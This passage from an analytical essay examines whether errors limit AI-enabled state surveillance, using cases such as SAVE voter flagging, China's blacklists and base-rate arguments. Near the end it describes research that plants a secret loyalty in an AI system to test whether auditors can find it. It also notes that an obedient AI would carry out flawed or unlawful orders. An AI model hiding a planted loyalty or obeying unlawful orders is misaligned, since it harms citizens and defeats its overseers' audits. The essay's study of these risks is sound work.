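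Obedient AI would also make bad records more dangerous, because human officials sometimes notice errors and object, as Missouri's county clerks did to SAVE's results. A program instructed to suspend every voter SAVE flagged would have done so, unless it was also instructed to look for mistakes.

### The Chinese score that did not exist

In the late 2010s, many Western accounts said that China would give each citizen a single score. The American Conservative quoted a New York Post headline that called the social credit system "a dystopian nightmare" and a China critic who wrote of "the world's first high-tech digital dictatorship". *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* described official work on a nationwide system that "would assess the conduct of every person in the country", and compared it to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In 2020 Kendall-Taylor and colleagues wrote that the Communist Party was already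 using AI to compile social credit scores from tax returns, bank statements, purchases and medical records, though it was still refining the system.

The Chinese government published a plan for a social credit system in 2014, but researchers such as Jeremy Daum and Vincent Brussee, who read the regulations and studied the local schemes, found no national score. Some cities ran their own points schemes, often with small rewards and little participation. Government agencies kept separate blacklists, many of them for companies that had broken regulations. Their records were in different formats and hard to combine, and much of the work involved no AI. Some foreign reports confused the government's plans with Sesame Credit, a private company's score for its customers.

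The blacklists still had real effects. Courts listed people who had not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, and blocked millions of their attempts to buy plane and high-speed train tickets. A court needed only one fact and the right identity number to do this. Western writers had overestimated how much information the government could combine, as critics of data banks had in the 1960s, but a simple list was enough to restrict travel.

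The government's guidelines of March 2025 focused on common rules for blacklisting, sharing data and clearing records. In 2026 the system is still a collection of lists and local schemes, which shows that forecasters can mistake a government's plan to combine data for the ability to do so. The lack of a national score doesn't prove that one is impossible, since the government may never have wanted the one that foreigners described.

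### The limits of prediction

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that software is bad at predicting what will happen to individual people, and that more data often will not help because much depends on chance and unrecorded facts. One of their examples is a contest in which 160 teams used years of survey data on several thousand American families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

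The contest is good evidence about predicting the future from surveys but weaker evidence about Amodei's list, because people already have opinions of the government and may have left signs of them in private messages, which the contestants did not have.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is less reassuring when the mistakes endanger people outside the organisation. US immigration officers, for example, began using Mobile Fortify before its tests were finished. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their book that institutions buy poor predictive tools because they are cheap, so the limits they describe restrict how accurate these tools are more than how much harm they do.

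Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the base-rate problem to dictatorships. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99% accurate will catch most of them but wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A ruler can raise the threshold for flagging people and miss more opponents, or lower it and punish more innocent people, which creates new opponents. They claim that better AI cannot remove this problem and that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic".

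That conclusion is too strong, because the 99% is an assumption. If the system wrongly flagged only one person in a million, it would flag the ten threats and about one innocent person. Cameras in London already give only about three false alerts per million faces. The main uncertainty is whether the available data can distinguish a future rebel from a harmless neighbour as well as a photograph distinguishes two faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian think it cannot, and they regard judging people the state does not already suspect as a different kind of task from recognising someone already on file.

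Citizens adapt to surveillance by leaving their phones at home or using coded language, so a system trained on their earlier behaviour becomes outdated. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. Better software would not remove either problem. But people who cannot safely phone or post messages will find it harder to organise a large protest, even if the police never identify them.

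Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic health codes, which labelled people green, yellow or red and could confine those labelled red. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian say such abuses added to the anger that led to nationwide protests that November, after which the government abandoned most of its restrictions. But people were also protesting against lockdowns that would have been just as strict with perfect data. And in Henan the false codes helped officials, since accurate ones would have let the depositors travel.

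### If AI replaces the analysts

The best reply to the sceptics is that errors limited past operators largely because they had too few people to check the results. Staff at Project Match and the Xinjiang platform had more hits than they could check. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes an expert, Stephenson, who said the limit on surveillance used to be collecting data and is now analysing it. Amodei gives the example of recording every conversation in public places, which he thinks the US Constitution would probably allow. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much speech, but AI could transcribe and interpret it.

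AI might also deal with the 10,000 false alarms in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example. In the test described earlier, identifying an anonymous forum member cost $1 to $4. If an AI agent could investigate each person for the same amount, checking them all would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If each new check cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 99% of the real threats, one check would leave about 100 innocent people on the list, and a second would leave about one.

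This works only if each check uses new evidence. A second program that reads the same ambiguous messages will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, as the witness did in Robert Williams's case. AI can do the work of analysts the government doesn't have, but it can't provide new evidence unless the government lets it collect more, for example by questioning people or accessing their phones.

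AI could also help the people under investigation. Amodei proposes that anyone facing action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. In a case like Raulinea Howard's, such an AI might have traced the bank account in minutes. It would not have helped people in Xinjiang, who had nowhere to present the evidence it found.

### Whether accuracy is the wrong complaint

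Some critics of surveillance object to debating errors at all. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that campaigns to fix bias in AI distract from the question of whether anyone should build a system at all, and that the fixes can require more data about the people the system treats badly. The same objection applies to accuracy, because if opponents complain only that a system flags the wrong people, its operator can answer by making it more accurate.

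In his statement on the Pentagon, Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, a reason that would still hold if the AI never made a mistake. But he rejected fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI is not reliable enough, an objection that would weaken as the technology improved. He offered to help the Pentagon improve it, but the Pentagon did not accept.

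Airline watchlist checks and SAVE became more accurate by using more personal information. London's police defended live facial recognition by citing its low rate of false alerts.

Correct matches can also harm people. In 2019 the surveillance system in Moscow's metro correctly identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone, so better software would not have helped him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the court found that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates privacy.

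However, people whom a system has wrongly flagged need a remedy now, and an error is often the easiest thing to prove in court. Some demands about accuracy also restrict the operator. Requiring officials to verify a hit before they stop a benefit makes each decision slower and more expensive. Critics can demand this without also demanding better data, which may only widen the search.

They can also seek limits that do not depend on accuracy. The judge who blocked the expanded SAVE relied on privacy law, but the Supreme Court later suspended her order. American law puts few limits on what the government can do with commercially available data, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), and Amodei wants Congress to stop agencies from buying such data for bulk analysis.

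### Evidence that should change minds

Anastasopoulos and Lian should reconsider if a system could repeatedly identify the few organisers of future protests among millions of people, with few wrong names, even after the public had learned how it worked. Investigators would also have to check for organisers it had missed among the people it did not flag. Anastasopoulos and Lian already accept that AI can recognise known opponents, so doing that would not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor should reconsider if predictions about individuals kept improving as models and data grew, and became much more accurate than those of simple formulas.

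People who expect accurate control should doubt it more if governments with strong AI and wide access to data kept arresting the wrong people and missing organisers. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues should doubt their forecast if dictatorships with extensive AI surveillance fell to protests as often as similar ones without it. Bostrom's standard would need a different test, because real attacks of that kind would be too rare and too destructive to use for measuring accuracy. A government could ask volunteers to imitate the preparations for an attack. The system would have to catch about 24,000 volunteers in a row for the government to be 95% confident that it missed fewer than one plotter in 8,000.

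The useful tests for AI-enabled coups concern obedience. Researchers can give AI systems unlawful orders and see whether they refuse. They can also plant a secret loyalty in a system and see whether auditors who do not know about it can find it. If systems reliably refused and auditors reliably found the loyalties, Davidson and his co-authors would have less reason to worry.

People who think it is a mistake to criticize these systems for inaccuracy could check what happened to systems after critical audits. If most shrank or closed, the criticism was more useful than they believe, but if most grew, campaigners for better records should worry that they are helping the operator. The cases in earlier sections are mixed, as the US terrorist watchlist grew after its audits, while London's police closed the Gangs Matrix but introduced another system.

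The governments that matter most to these forecasts are the least likely to publish such results. A lack of protest in a dictatorship is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that surveillance finds organisers early, that people wrongly believe it does, or that few of them want to protest.
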